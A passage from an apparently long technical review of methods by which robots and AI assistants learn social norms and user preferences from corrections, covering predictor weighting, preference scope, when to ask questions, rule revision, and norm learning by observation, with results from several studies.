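Here p_c(a) is predictor c's estimate for action a. Its starting weight, π_c, is 0.6 for the rules and 0.2 for each of the others. Its track record, L_c, is the product of the probabilities it gave to all the verdicts that followed.

For example, suppose the robot has received two verdicts. The rules had given them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, memory 0.9 and 0.8, and the open learner 0.75 and 0.25. The products are then:

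rules: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.120
memory: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144
open learner: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0375

Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.40 for the rules, 0.48 for memory and 0.12 for the open learner. Two good predictions have raised memory's weight from 0.20 to 0.48. If the estimated chance that an action is acceptable is now 0.3 from the rules, 0.6 from memory and 1 from the open learner, the weighted average is about 0.53.

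The robot skips the averaging and uses memory alone if it already has a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene. Two scenes count as nearly identical if the distance between a vision network's numerical descriptions of them is below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues added this exception because the track records combine results from every scene. A run of successes in new scenes could make the rules outweigh memory in a scene the robot had met before, even if its camera had misread the objects.

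The robot then picks the action with the highest probability. If that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75 and the robot has a question left, it asks. The answer covers every action on the menu. Otherwise, the robot acts if the probability is at least 0.5 and holds off if it is lower.

The gate could cause trouble in a care home. The lounge looks much the same to a camera whether or not a woman sitting there is on the phone, so a robot that relied on visual similarity might treat the two scenes as identical and stay silent after her call had ended. To avoid this, the description of the scene would have to include whatever affects what people want, such as a call, a visitor or an earlier request for quiet.

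### Results at 150 simulated sites

In the main test, Zhang and colleagues generated 150 sites, each with its own hidden rule about objects on a table. They had fixed their analysis plan beforehand. The robot had 40 jobs at each site. It received full feedback on the first four, and the researchers scored the other 36, giving +1 for an acceptable action, −1 for an unacceptable one and 0 for holding off. A question cost 0.5, with at most three per site. In one version every scene was new, and in the other about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier scene. The table gives the average score per job, or net utility:

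| | New scenes | Repeated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.490 | 0.597 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| Memory alone, may ask | 0.532 | 0.651 |
| Scope ladder, may ask | 0.583 | 0.681 |
| Robot that knows the rule | 0.864 | 0.853 |

In new scenes, the ladder led memory by 0.074 (95% confidence interval 0.042 to 0.108), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain is still modest, at about one and a half more acceptable actions and one fewer wrong action over 36 jobs. It closes roughly a fifth of the gap to a robot given the rule. In repeated scenes, memory with about two questions per site did as well as the ladder with no questions.

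A separate test on another 150 sites compared the parts of the method. In new scenes, most of the gain came from the rules. In repeated scenes, the rules and open learner without memory did worse than memory alone, and the ladder's lead came from the gate. Giving the rules and open learner perfect information about the objects, instead of what the camera detected, raised their score in new scenes by 0.131. That is more than the ladder's advantage over memory, so improving a robot's perception may help more than improving how it generalises. For the care-home robot, better perception could mean detecting telephone calls reliably.

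Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by deleting the true rule's family from the robot's list, so the robot always had to use approximations. But the deleted families came from the same grammar, and the researchers recommend testing on rules written by other people. When the rules were written separately and the grammar could not express them, the ladder's lead over memory shrank to 0.022.

The simulated person also gave a correct verdict after every completed action. Real people give feedback less readily, as Yasuda and her co-authors found, so a robot should not treat silence as approval.

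### When the rule changes without notice

At some sites, the hidden rule changed halfway through without notice. The ladder then lost its advantage in repeated scenes because it relied on memories from before the change. It scored 0.298 after the change, against 0.317 for memory alone. In the other 150-site test, the ladder scored higher, 0.372 against 0.351, so neither method is clearly better. When both could ask questions, they scored about the same in repeated scenes, but the ladder led by 0.167 in new scenes, where it had no outdated memory to reuse.

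Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting stale memories. When someone rejected an action, the robot erased earlier approvals of that action in scenes it perceived as the same. After the rule changed, this raised the score in repeated scenes from 0.351 to 0.378. A robot that knew the new rule would have scored 0.883.

A small demonstration shows that the asking rule can miss a change in a norm. A simulated arm had to put a bowl on the white plate for six jobs, and then on the blue plate. It asked one question at the start and made all five of its placements before the change correctly. After the change, it put the bowl on the white plate three more times without asking. Its confidence had fallen only to about 0.84, and it asked only below 0.75. Past success had kept its confidence too high to trigger a question, so it would need some other way to detect that a norm had changed.

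### Comparison with language-model agents

In a further trial, a simulated humanoid robot pushed coloured blocks and cups across a table. Zhang and colleagues compared the ladder with an agent that used the language model gpt-6.1-sol. The agent could look up similar and recent examples, and it kept its own editable notes on the rules. Each method did 120 scored jobs in six series of 20, and the rule changed without notice in three of them.

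A second trial used new scenes and an adaptation of *CarryOn* (2026), a system for robot assistants that keeps revisable memories of users and their surroundings. The adaptation kept CarryOn's memory but received yes-or-no verdicts instead of conversation, so its results are weak evidence about the full system.

| | Ladder, first trial | gpt-6.1-sol agent | Ladder, second trial | CarryOn adaptation |
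|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable jobs completed (of 120) | 96 | 94 | 96 | 90 |
| Wrong actions attempted | 13 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Optional questions | 6 | 11 | 7 | 17 |
| Decisions that ran out of time | 0 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Acceptable jobs after a rule change (of 30) | 21 | 23 | 17 | 22 |

The ladder asked fewer questions, while the language models attempted fewer wrong actions and handled changed rules better. Six series per trial are too few to establish any of these differences. The language models also failed some jobs because they exceeded the 60-second limit on a decision. The gpt-6.1-sol agent took about 31 seconds on average, far too slow for a robot deciding whether to greet someone walking past. A home could use such a model between encounters to review the day's corrections and update the rules the robot follows the next morning.

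All the evidence for CRAFT comes from simulated tests of where to put objects and which ones to move, and no person corrected the robot. The evidence supports a way of combining memory with rules, but it does not show that the method would work for speech, noise or privacy.

### Letting a language model judge the reach

The ladder needs several verdicts before its track records are informative. But a language model can suggest how far a correction applies after a single instance, because its training data contain much about what people usually want. For example, someone who asks for quiet during a telephone call would probably like it during a video call too.

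*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a method of this kind, FLEX. The robot scores its possible movements by features, which are measurable properties such as the distance from a laptop. If a user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the list of features in three steps:

1. It *adds* distance from the laptop, if nothing on the list already covers the complaint.
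2. It *generalises* that feature to electronic devices, after working out the purpose of the correction.
3. It *masks* features that don't matter to the user, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature. Generalising applies a correction to more situations, and masking removes distinctions the robot does not need to make.

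In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. When the robot needed only to generalise a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and the alternatives scored between 0.59 and 0.72. The scores of a language model that rewrote the whole list at once varied from 0.64 to 0.99, so splitting the edit into separate steps seems to help. *GIFT* (2026) supports generalising by purpose. Its method infers the intention behind a person's demonstrations, and it did better with unfamiliar objects than methods that relied on similar appearance or wording.

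Twelve people also corrected a simulated robot arm by typing to it, and they rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than either alternative. But the researchers had chosen the preferences and showed participants the movement to aim for, so the corrections did not express the participants' own wishes. The preferences were also widely shared, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

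This limitation is serious in a care home, where many corrections are personal. If a resident objects to the robot's greeting because its voice reminds her of an old answering machine, a language model would probably infer that she wants quiet. The robot would then stop talking to her, even though a different voice would have solved the problem.

One way to combine the two approaches is to let the language model propose rules and then weight them by their track records. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this, adding a fairly small language model to the ladder as an extra source of rules, but it made the ladder less reliable in preliminary tests. They have not tried a more capable model, so it is still unclear whether the combination could work.

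### Preferences that spread too far

Language models that remember their users tend to apply preferences too broadly. *RLVF*, a 2024 paper, measured this problem as overgeneralisation, in which a model applies verbal feedback to requests where it is irrelevant. The researchers tested each piece of feedback on requests it should affect and on requests it should not. The same approach would be a good way to test robots. Their training method greatly reduced overgeneralisation, though the model followed feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

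More recent benchmarks show the same problem in newer systems. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models which were better at applying a preference where it belonged also applied it more often where it did not. They seemed to become more or less likely to apply all their stored preferences together. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a user in a personal session asked an assistant to handle one task at a time. The assistant remembered the preference but not its context, and applied it at work too. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that applied one user's preference to other people or to a shared decision, much as a robot might silence the whole lounge for one resident.

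Asking a model whether a preference applies may not show whether it will use that preference in the wrong context. *PairPref* (2026) found that models often picked the right reply from a set of options but used the preference in both contexts when they wrote their own replies. A home should therefore test what the robot does in the lounge as well as whether its software can tell when a preference applies.

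A correction's reach can also grow gradually. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes how a preference for a fast checkout can turn, over many conversations, into permission to buy things without confirmation. In the care home, "greet her more softly" could become "don't greet her" and then "don't remind her aloud", although nobody asked for either. If the robot keeps the resident's original words with the rule, a nurse can see how much the rule has changed.

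### "This time" and "from now on"

People sometimes state how long a correction should last. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such wording to decide what a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software, should remember. "Be detailed this time" changes one answer and leaves a stored preference for short answers alone, whereas "From now on, be more detailed" changes the stored preference. The paper also distinguishes corrections by where they apply. An instruction "for this refactor only" (while tidying up existing code) is temporary, but one that begins "in this project" creates a lasting rule for that project.

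TellOnce first checks whether the user's message might contain a lasting requirement, then reads the recent conversation to find out what the message refers to. Next, it compares its interpretation with the user's exact words and the existing rules. It can then reuse, revise or replace a rule, or add a new one. Exceptions stay attached to the rule they modify. If the scope is still unclear after a second look at the conversation, TellOnce stores no lasting rule.

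Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce with three language models and simulated users. After a learning phase, they froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best competing memory system. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.8% and 88.1%. TellOnce had the lowest rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but an agent that violates a known preference in a third of rounds is still far from reliable.

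Part of the improvement came from checking the agent's work against the rules. When the Luna agent only received the relevant rules as text, it violated preferences in 49.8% of rounds. So a system may fail to act on a correction even when it has stored it with the right scope. The test is less informative about corrections applied too widely, because the violation rate counts only preferences relevant to the task, and an agent could follow a rule where it didn't belong and still score well.

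Several of these ideas would carry over to the care-home robot. It can listen for phrases such as "just now", "while I'm on the phone" or "never in the mornings", and store the limit with the rule. It can finish an encounter under one set of rules and adopt any changes before the next, so that its behaviour doesn't change mid-sentence. It can also check a greeting against the rules before speaking, which matters more for a robot than for a coding agent because TellOnce can have a draft reply rewritten, but a robot can't take back a greeting it has spoken.

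*VISAGENT* (2026) describes a voice assistant that keeps three separate kinds of memory: preferences that users state as general, habits that it infers from repeated choices, and the temporary context of a task. The care-home robot could sort corrections the same way. It would store "Quiet, please" as temporary context. If a resident regularly waved it away after lunch, it would store that as an inferred habit. Only "please never vacuum while I'm in here" would count as a stated preference.

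Other parts of TellOnce fit a robot less well. A programmer types full sentences and usually has the authority to set rules for the project. A resident may say only "shh", which doesn't indicate how long the robot should stay quiet, and she cannot set rules for her neighbours. Creating no lasting rule from an unclear correction is a sensible default, because it avoids the broad mistakes that are hardest to discover. But the robot still has to be quiet at that moment, and it should remember the incident. Otherwise it would treat each "shh" as the first, even if she said it every afternoon for a month.

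### When a question is worth the interruption

The robot could simply ask what she meant. But she has just asked for quiet, so a spoken question is itself an intrusion. The price of a question can even change which system looks better. In the trial with gpt-6.1-sol, subtract the wrong actions each method completed from its acceptable jobs, and then charge c points for each optional question:

ladder: 96 − 12 − 6c = 84 − 6c
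language-model agent: 94 − 8 − 11c = 86 − 11c

The language-model agent does better than the ladder if the burden a question puts on a person is less than 0.4 of the benefit of an acceptable job, and worse if it is more. Zhang and colleagues did not measure that burden.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a rule for deciding when to ask. Their robot helps someone cook and has to guess which dish they are making. It measures its uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible goal. Entropy is zero if one goal is certain and highest, at log n, if all n goals are equally likely. The robot asks when

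H > C(t) × log n

C(t) is the penalty for interrupting. It is highest just after the robot asks a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so that the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

Suppose, with invented figures, that C starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 over ten minutes. If four readings of "quiet, please" are equally likely, H is log 4, so the robot may ask at once. If one reading has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, H is 0.42 × log 4, so the robot has to wait until about eight minutes after its previous question.

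This rule limits nagging, but it leaves out two things that matter in a care home. The penalty for asking depends only on the time since the last question, so it is no higher for someone who has asked for quiet. The rule also doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the robot does. If the robot should keep quiet for the next hour under all four readings, it doesn't need to ask during that hour.

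A comparison of expected losses can include both. Suppose the robot meets the same woman in the lounge the next day, this time with no telephone, and estimates a 50% chance that she still wants quiet. An unwelcome greeting counts as a loss of 3 units, and withholding a welcome one as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for greeting her and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for staying silent, so silence is better. Knowing her wishes would remove that remaining 0.5, but a spoken question is as intrusive as a greeting if she wants quiet, so asking has an expected loss of 1.5, more than it could save.

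Asking her isn't worthwhile for a single meeting. If her answer also settles later meetings, it avoids a loss of 0.5 each time, so asking breaks even after three. If the robot were already 90% sure that she wanted quiet, the loss would be only 0.1 per meeting from staying silent and 2.7 from asking, so asking would take 27 meetings to break even. Asking is therefore most useful when the robot is unsure, the situation recurs often and the answer will remain true for some time.

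The timing of an interruption also affects how disruptive it is. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues on people working at a computer. When they were interrupted in the middle of a task rather than at a natural break, they made more errors, felt more discomfort and anxiety, and took longer to finish. This suggests that the robot should wait until the woman has put the telephone down.

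Waiting too long to ask also has a drawback, since people may forget the details. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wearing smart glasses tidied objects in a simulated home and taught a robot about their belongings in three ways: on their own initiative, by answering questions afterwards, and by answering questions as they worked. When they answered during the task, they had less need to reconstruct the situation from memory. Eleven ranked this method first, although some felt interrupted and others preferred to wait until they had finished. The participants were there to teach the robot and hadn't asked it to be quiet, so they probably tolerated questions better than a resident would. For her, a good moment might be shortly after the call, while she still remembers what bothered her.

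The robot can also choose the question it expects to reduce entropy, or uncertainty, the most, as Ghose and colleagues do. With four equally likely readings, a question that splits them two against two removes one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. A question that singles out one reading removes only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer will usually be "no". For simplicity, Ghose and colleagues treat every answer as equally likely. In this example, that would value the second question at 1.21 bits and wrongly rank it above the first, so a robot should estimate how likely each answer is.

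Limiting the number of questions a robot can ask keeps it from bothering people every time it is unsure. *PACT* (2026) describes a household robot whose software receives a daily question limit and a count of the questions it has already asked. In a care home, each resident should have a separate limit, or the robot could use all of the day's questions on the one person whose wishes are hardest for it to predict.

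The robot could also ask her silently, by showing "Quiet just for this call?" on its screen with buttons for yes and no. If she doesn't answer, it could stay quiet around her for the rest of the afternoon. If it suspects a house custom, a nurse is a better person to ask, because she knows about the other residents and has not asked to be left in peace.

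## Revising a rule from a few signals

After the robot works out which situations a correction covers, it must decide how much to change the rule for those situations. One objection may mean that the rule is wrong, or only that the person was temporarily less tolerant, for example because of a headache. The robot will behave erratically if it rewrites its rules after every complaint, but waiting for proof will mean annoying people for weeks.

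### Counting cases

The simplest method is to count. Take the rule "speaking aloud in the lounge in the evening is acceptable", and suppose, with invented figures, that the robot has ten cases on record, eight favourable and two unfavourable. Its estimate that speaking is acceptable is the favourable share:

estimate = favourable cases / all cases = 8 / 10 = 0.80

Suppose also that the robot speaks as long as the estimate is at least 0.5. Each objection adds one unfavourable case, unless the designers give explicit requests such as "please don't talk in here in the evening" more weight:

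| New evidence | Favourable | Unfavourable | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Three objections | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Seven objections | 8 | 9 | 0.47 |
| One request that counts as five cases | 8 | 7 | 0.53 |
| Two requests that count as five cases each | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |

Without weighting, the robot stops speaking only after the seventh objection. If each request counts as five cases, it stops after the second request. Some extra weight is reasonable because a request is much less ambiguous than a curt answer or a turned back. By the same reasoning, a curt answer might count as half a case.

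The size of the starting counts matters too. An estimate of 0.80 based on 80 favourable and 20 unfavourable cases would need 61 plain objections to fall below 0.5. Designers who enter a rule from the staff manual have to invent its starting counts, and their choice determines how much evidence the robot will need to revise the rule.

Weighting requests for quiet heavily can eventually silence a robot in a lounge where most people are happy to hear it. Suppose four evenings in five go well and on the fifth somebody asks for quiet, which counts five times as much as a good evening. Over many evenings, the favourable count grows by an average of 0.8 per evening and the unfavourable count by 0.2 × 5 = 1. The estimate then drifts towards 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, and the robot falls silent. Giving explicit praise the same weight would correct this in principle, but the robot will seldom receive any. A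 safer design uses the heavy weight for the robot's behaviour that evening and a smaller one for the stored rule.

The count also treats all objections alike, even if all seven come from one resident. The robot could accept at most one case per person per evening and keep separate counts for people who object repeatedly.

### When silence removes the evidence

After the seventh objection, the robot stops speaking in the lounge in the evening. One friendly reaction would bring the estimate back to 0.50, but it stays at 0.47 because nobody can react to the robot's voice when it doesn't speak.

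Bad luck at the start can therefore silence a robot permanently. Suppose six people in ten welcome its voice, and it starts with counts of one favourable and one unfavourable case. Four times in ten, the first person objects, the estimate drops to 1/3, and the robot never speaks there again. The estimate may also fall below 0.5 after a later meeting. If the meetings continue indefinitely, the chance that the robot ends up silent is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. With the starting counts of eight and two, objections must outnumber welcomes by seven before the robot stops, and the chance falls to (0.4 / 0.6)⁷, or about 6%. Large starting counts make a robot slower to learn but less likely to fall silent permanently because of early objections.

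Besides occasionally testing the rule of silence with a soft remark, the robot could give the rule an end date and ask a nurse before renewing it. It could also listen for whether residents and staff talk in the lounge in the evening. Listening disturbs nobody, but people may accept a neighbour's voice and still object to a robot's.

The problem gets worse if the robot treats its own silence as evidence. Suppose it stays silent for ten evenings, nobody complains, and its software counts each evening as a case against speaking. The estimate falls from 8/17 to 8/27, or 0.30, without any new feedback from people.

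### Learning what belongs to whom

Counting signals changes a rule's strength but not its wording. Often the wording is the problem because the rule lacks a condition, and the robot has to work out which one. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) describe a system that does this for ownership norms, which they ran on Baxter, a two-armed robot.

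Suppose a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should leave the mug alone, and that the first is the reason for the second. The robot stores these separately, as a probability that Casey owns the mug, a permission or prohibition for that one object, and a general rule such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". It assumes an action is allowed unless a rule forbids it.

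The system learns general rules from single cases in two ways:

1. When someone forbids an action that no rule covers, it starts with a rule that forbids the action everywhere. It then adds conditions, such as an owner, a colour or a place, until the rule still covers the new case but wrongly forbids as few permitted ones as possible. It keeps the rule only if few such errors remain.
2. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, it looks for a narrow description of the new case and cuts that out of the rule, while keeping as many of the known prohibitions as it can.

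People can also state a rule outright, and the system learns it from that single statement (one-shot learning). The system assumes that a stated rule may be missing a condition but is not too narrow. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it", but rarely means that nobody's belongings should be touched. So the system adds conditions to a stated rule if earlier cases contradict it, but never widens it.

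An objection can also mean that the rule is right and the robot has a fact wrong. If the robot may not throw away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup that it took to be ownerless, the likeliest explanation is that the cup has an owner. Tan and colleagues calculate this with Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the care-home robot has one rule against clearing a resident's own mug and another against clearing a mug still in use. Before anyone speaks, it estimates a 0.2 chance that a certain mug is a resident's own and an independent 0.3 chance that it is still in use. The chance that at least one rule forbids clearing it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. If a nurse then says "leave that one", the chance that the mug is a resident's own rises to 0.2 / 0.44, or about 0.45. If the robot had only the ownership rule, the same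 words would raise that chance to 1, because it would have no other explanation for them, so a robot with an incomplete list of rules can become certain of something false.

The system needs a way to choose between correcting a fact and correcting a rule. Tan and colleagues use a rough test. If more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions that people have given conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about owners. A single conflict is therefore enough to start the search when the system has nine stored cases, while six are needed when it has 50. The researchers say they chose this test because they had no principled way to assign starting probabilities to rules.

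The learning was tested in simulation with 20 coloured blocks, three owners and three hidden rules. When the system knew the owners and received a verdict on every block, the rules it learned classified 99.5% of cases correctly. Accuracy fell to 94.5% with verdicts on half the blocks and 78.7% with verdicts on a quarter. Allowing everything would have scored 58.3%. With verdicts on only a quarter of the blocks, the learned rules fitted most cases but often differed a good deal from the real ones. For instance, a robot might conclude that it must not touch anything red when the red things happen to belong to one person. Because the rules are readable, a person can spot that mistake and state the right rule.

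In a second test, the system had to throw away all 20 blocks except those the rules protected. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that could not learn. But the simulated teacher also corrected it whenever it wrongly left a block alone. If nobody corrected a decision, the system stored its own prediction as a confirmed case. This works when the teacher is that attentive. In a care home, though, few people would notice when the robot withheld a greeting, so the system would store that decision as confirmed even if it was wrong.

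A video demonstration shows another weakness. One user claims an object, and when a second user tells Baxter to throw it away, the robot refuses and apologises. The second user then claims to be the object's only owner, and the robot throws it away. The system learns from a single sentence because it accepts the speaker's claim as true, so a care home would have to decide whose claims a robot should accept before letting it clear away anyone's belongings.

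### Asking a partner about each place

Tan and colleagues' robot waits for somebody to correct it. A robot can also ask before it does anything wrong, as Pepper did on its campus tour in Ayub and Wagner's study. Pepper stored the answers as intervals, which Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle had devised but not tried on a robot.

To recognise where it was, Pepper filmed each place for 20 seconds, guessed the type of room or declared it new, and asked the experimenter to confirm. It was right in eight of the ten places. It then chose at random which of its six actions, such as talking loudly, listening or walking, to ask about. The answers took about ten seconds in all, but Pepper never asked some questions. After two visits to libraries, it had no information on whether it could walk in one.

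Pepper's updates also seem to depend on the order of the answers. In the libraries, a "no" followed by a "yes" gave [0, 0.5] for quiet talking. Elsewhere the results include intervals of [0.5, 1], presumably where a "yes" came first. If so, the first person a robot asks has more influence than the second.

Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine evidence in this theory, doesn't depend on order. The robot multiplies the weights from the two sources, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose it treats each answer as 80% reliable. A "no" then puts 0.8 on "no" and leaves 0.2 undecided, so the interval for "quiet talking is allowed" is [0, 0.2]. A "yes" from a second person gives four products:

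yes: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
no: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
undecided: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
contradictory: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Without the contradictory part, the total is 0.36. Dividing the remaining parts by this total gives 0.44 for "yes", 0.44 for "no" and 0.11 undecided, so the interval for "yes" is [0.44, 0.56]. Two "no" answers would have given [0, 0.04]. The discarded 0.64 is worth recording as a sign that the two libraries may need separate rules.

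Ayub and Wagner assumed that every answer was correct. Their experiment shows that a robot can collect norms quickly in conversation, but they left the use of those norms for later work. No one has yet shown Pepper acting on one, for example by lowering its voice in a library.

### Letting a language model rewrite the list

Language models make it possible to revise rules written in ordinary sentences. The navigation system that Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* keeps such a list and changes it whenever a user expresses a preference. It works in three steps:

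1. A model that interprets images describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting, nearby objects and whether people are present.
2. A language model receives this description, the user's words and the existing rules. It adds a rule, modifies one, or deletes any that the new preference contradicts. It also writes an explanation of each rule it generates.
3. Another language model turns the rules that apply into four numbers between 0 and 1, which tell the robot's motion software how much to value a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed.

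The robot must reach its goal and avoid collisions, and the language model should reject any user preference that conflicts with either aim.

In effect, one contradictory sentence removes the old behaviour, however many people liked it. This works when a manager announces a new procedure, but it works badly in a shared lounge, where one resident might ask the robot to keep its distance and another might ask it to come closer so that she can hear it. A rule records the room, the lighting, the presence of people and the relevant objects, but not who asked for it, so each resident's request could delete the other's. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that conflicting preferences may cause trouble, and suggest that the robot should then ask the user how to update the rules.

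Twenty-four people looked at pictures of indoor scenes, entered preferences on a screen, and rated the rules that two language models produced. The better model's rules averaged 6.35 for clarity on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also ran a wheeled robot in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, five times in each condition. When the robot had a rule to stay away from people, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in the office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen. The stored rule did change how the robot moved, but none of these tests measured whether the model deleted the right rules.

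As a side effect, the rule also cut the robot's average speed in the kitchen from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. Someone who asked only for more space might not want the robot to take more than twice as long to leave.

The three steps took about 10, 6 and 3 seconds. The robot keeps moving under its old settings until they finish, so a new preference affects its behaviour after roughly 19 seconds. A resident who asks for more room as the robot rolls by will see no difference until the next time it passes, unless a faster rule makes it stop or back away.

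### Deciding whether errors justify a change

When a robot makes a wrong choice, the rule may be wrong, but the language model may also have misapplied a good rule, or the situation may have been unusual. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, therefore add a check after an error, before revising the rules. Their program, CLIPR, chooses among household actions, such as which drink to bring when someone asks for "something to drink with my sandwich". It first asks the user a few questions and turns the answers into a numbered list of rules, for instance that drinks should always be cold.

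CLIPR then makes its choices in batches and records the share that the user accepts. A component called the critic steps in early on, before there is any record to compare with, and later only when

average past accuracy − accuracy in this batch > α × standard deviation

where α is usually 1.5. Suppose four batches scored 90%, 80%, 90% and 80%, and the fifth scores 75%. Over all five, the average is 83% and the standard deviation 6, so the critic would act only below 74% and leaves the rules alone. If the fifth batch scores 60%, the average is 80% and the standard deviation about 11. The bar is then about 64%, and the critic takes a closer look.

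The critic, a language model, next decides whether the errors are worth investigating, whether to ask the user about them, and whether the answer calls for a new rule. CLIPR then tests any new list of rules by rerunning the decisions it has made since the last review, and adopts the new list only if it does at least as well as the old one.

Hyk and Saisubramanian evaluated this last step with a simulated user that gave false answers, which contradicted its own preferences and changed from one question to the next. Across three sets of household tasks, the models proposed 33 revisions based on these answers, and the test let through eight, about a quarter. Accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the test, so the protection was real but modest.

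Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then used CLIPR and two other methods for kitchen requests. On familiar kinds of request, CLIPR chose what they wanted 84% of the time, against 69.5% and 61.4% for the others. On unfamiliar kinds, CLIPR scored 87.3% and the better of the other two methods scored 85.3%, a difference that was not significant. All but one participant agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

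A similar check would help a robot that receives an occasional unreasonable complaint, but CLIPR makes two assumptions that don't hold in a care home. It assumes that the user accepts or rejects every decision and names the right one after a rejection, and that preferences stay the same. If residents' preferences have really changed, the older decisions still support the old rule, and the check may reject the correct revision.

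The critic also responds only to drops in accuracy. A robot that has annoyed people half the time since its second week shows no drop, so a home robot would also need to meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

### Learning from what other people do

All these methods rely on someone speaking to the robot. But the robot spends most of its day among people who already follow the norms, and it could learn by observing them. This would also ease the missing-evidence problem, because a robot that has stopped talking can still hear other people talk.

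Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, show how such learning can work without sanctions. Their learner assumes that everyone around it shares the same norms while pursuing their own goals. For each possible norm, it compares how likely people's actions would be if the norm existed with how likely they would be if it didn't. When someone spends effort or gives up a reward for no visible reason, that is good evidence of a norm.

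In another example with invented figures, the robot starts with a 5% belief that there is a custom of not speaking in the east corridor after lunch. If the custom exists, people pass each other silently 95% of the time, and if not, 50%. Each silent encounter therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The belief rises to 57% after five silent encounters and 90% after eight, so the robot can become fairly confident in an afternoon without disturbing anyone. A single "hello" after that multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, which lowers the belief from 90% to 47%.

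In one simulation, a newcomer watched three experienced agents gather apples, keep a river clean and pay each other for work. It considered 68 possible norms, five of which the other agents followed. Within 300 steps it had found 83% of those five on average, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it inferred were ones the other agents followed.

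Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. Others came from things that never happened. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so the newcomer never saw anyone walking about while it was very dirty, and concluded that doing so was forbidden. In the same way, a care-home robot that never sees anyone enter the garden in winter could decide that nobody may. The newcomer also underrated a real norm because it was hard to follow. Farmers had to chase after cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer's belief in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a better learner should recognise when a situation has simply not arisen and when a duty is hard to fulfil.

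### NormGym: learning an arbitrary custom from scratch

Their learner chose from a list of norms that the researchers had written, but a language model could in principle generate the norm without a list. To test this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created *NormGym*, a simulated community in which a newcomer has to discover a single hidden rule.

The community consists of six to ten agents that move one square at a time around a grid representing a public place, such as a café, a library or a hospital. Each agent has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. All but the newcomer are scripted. If an agent breaks the norm, its action still succeeds, but a red cross visible to everyone appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

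Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms and made them deliberately arbitrary, so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling ordinary manners. The norms fall into four families:

- **Access** (12 norms): where an agent may go, such as leaving only by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11): how or when it may act, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16): how to queue, for example in a zigzag that starts to the right.
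- **Allocation** (11): who gets what, such as a separate seating area for each of three groups.

A newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At every step it chooses a move and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It can consult its last ten steps and up to five earlier steps at which it saw a violation. At least one scripted agent ignores the norm, so there are always sanctions to observe. The newcomer can't revise its statement of the norm after the 200 steps. It then makes three visits to the café and three to a place it has not seen before. The researchers arranged every visit so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

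The main score, joint success, is the share of visits in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation:

| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new place | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
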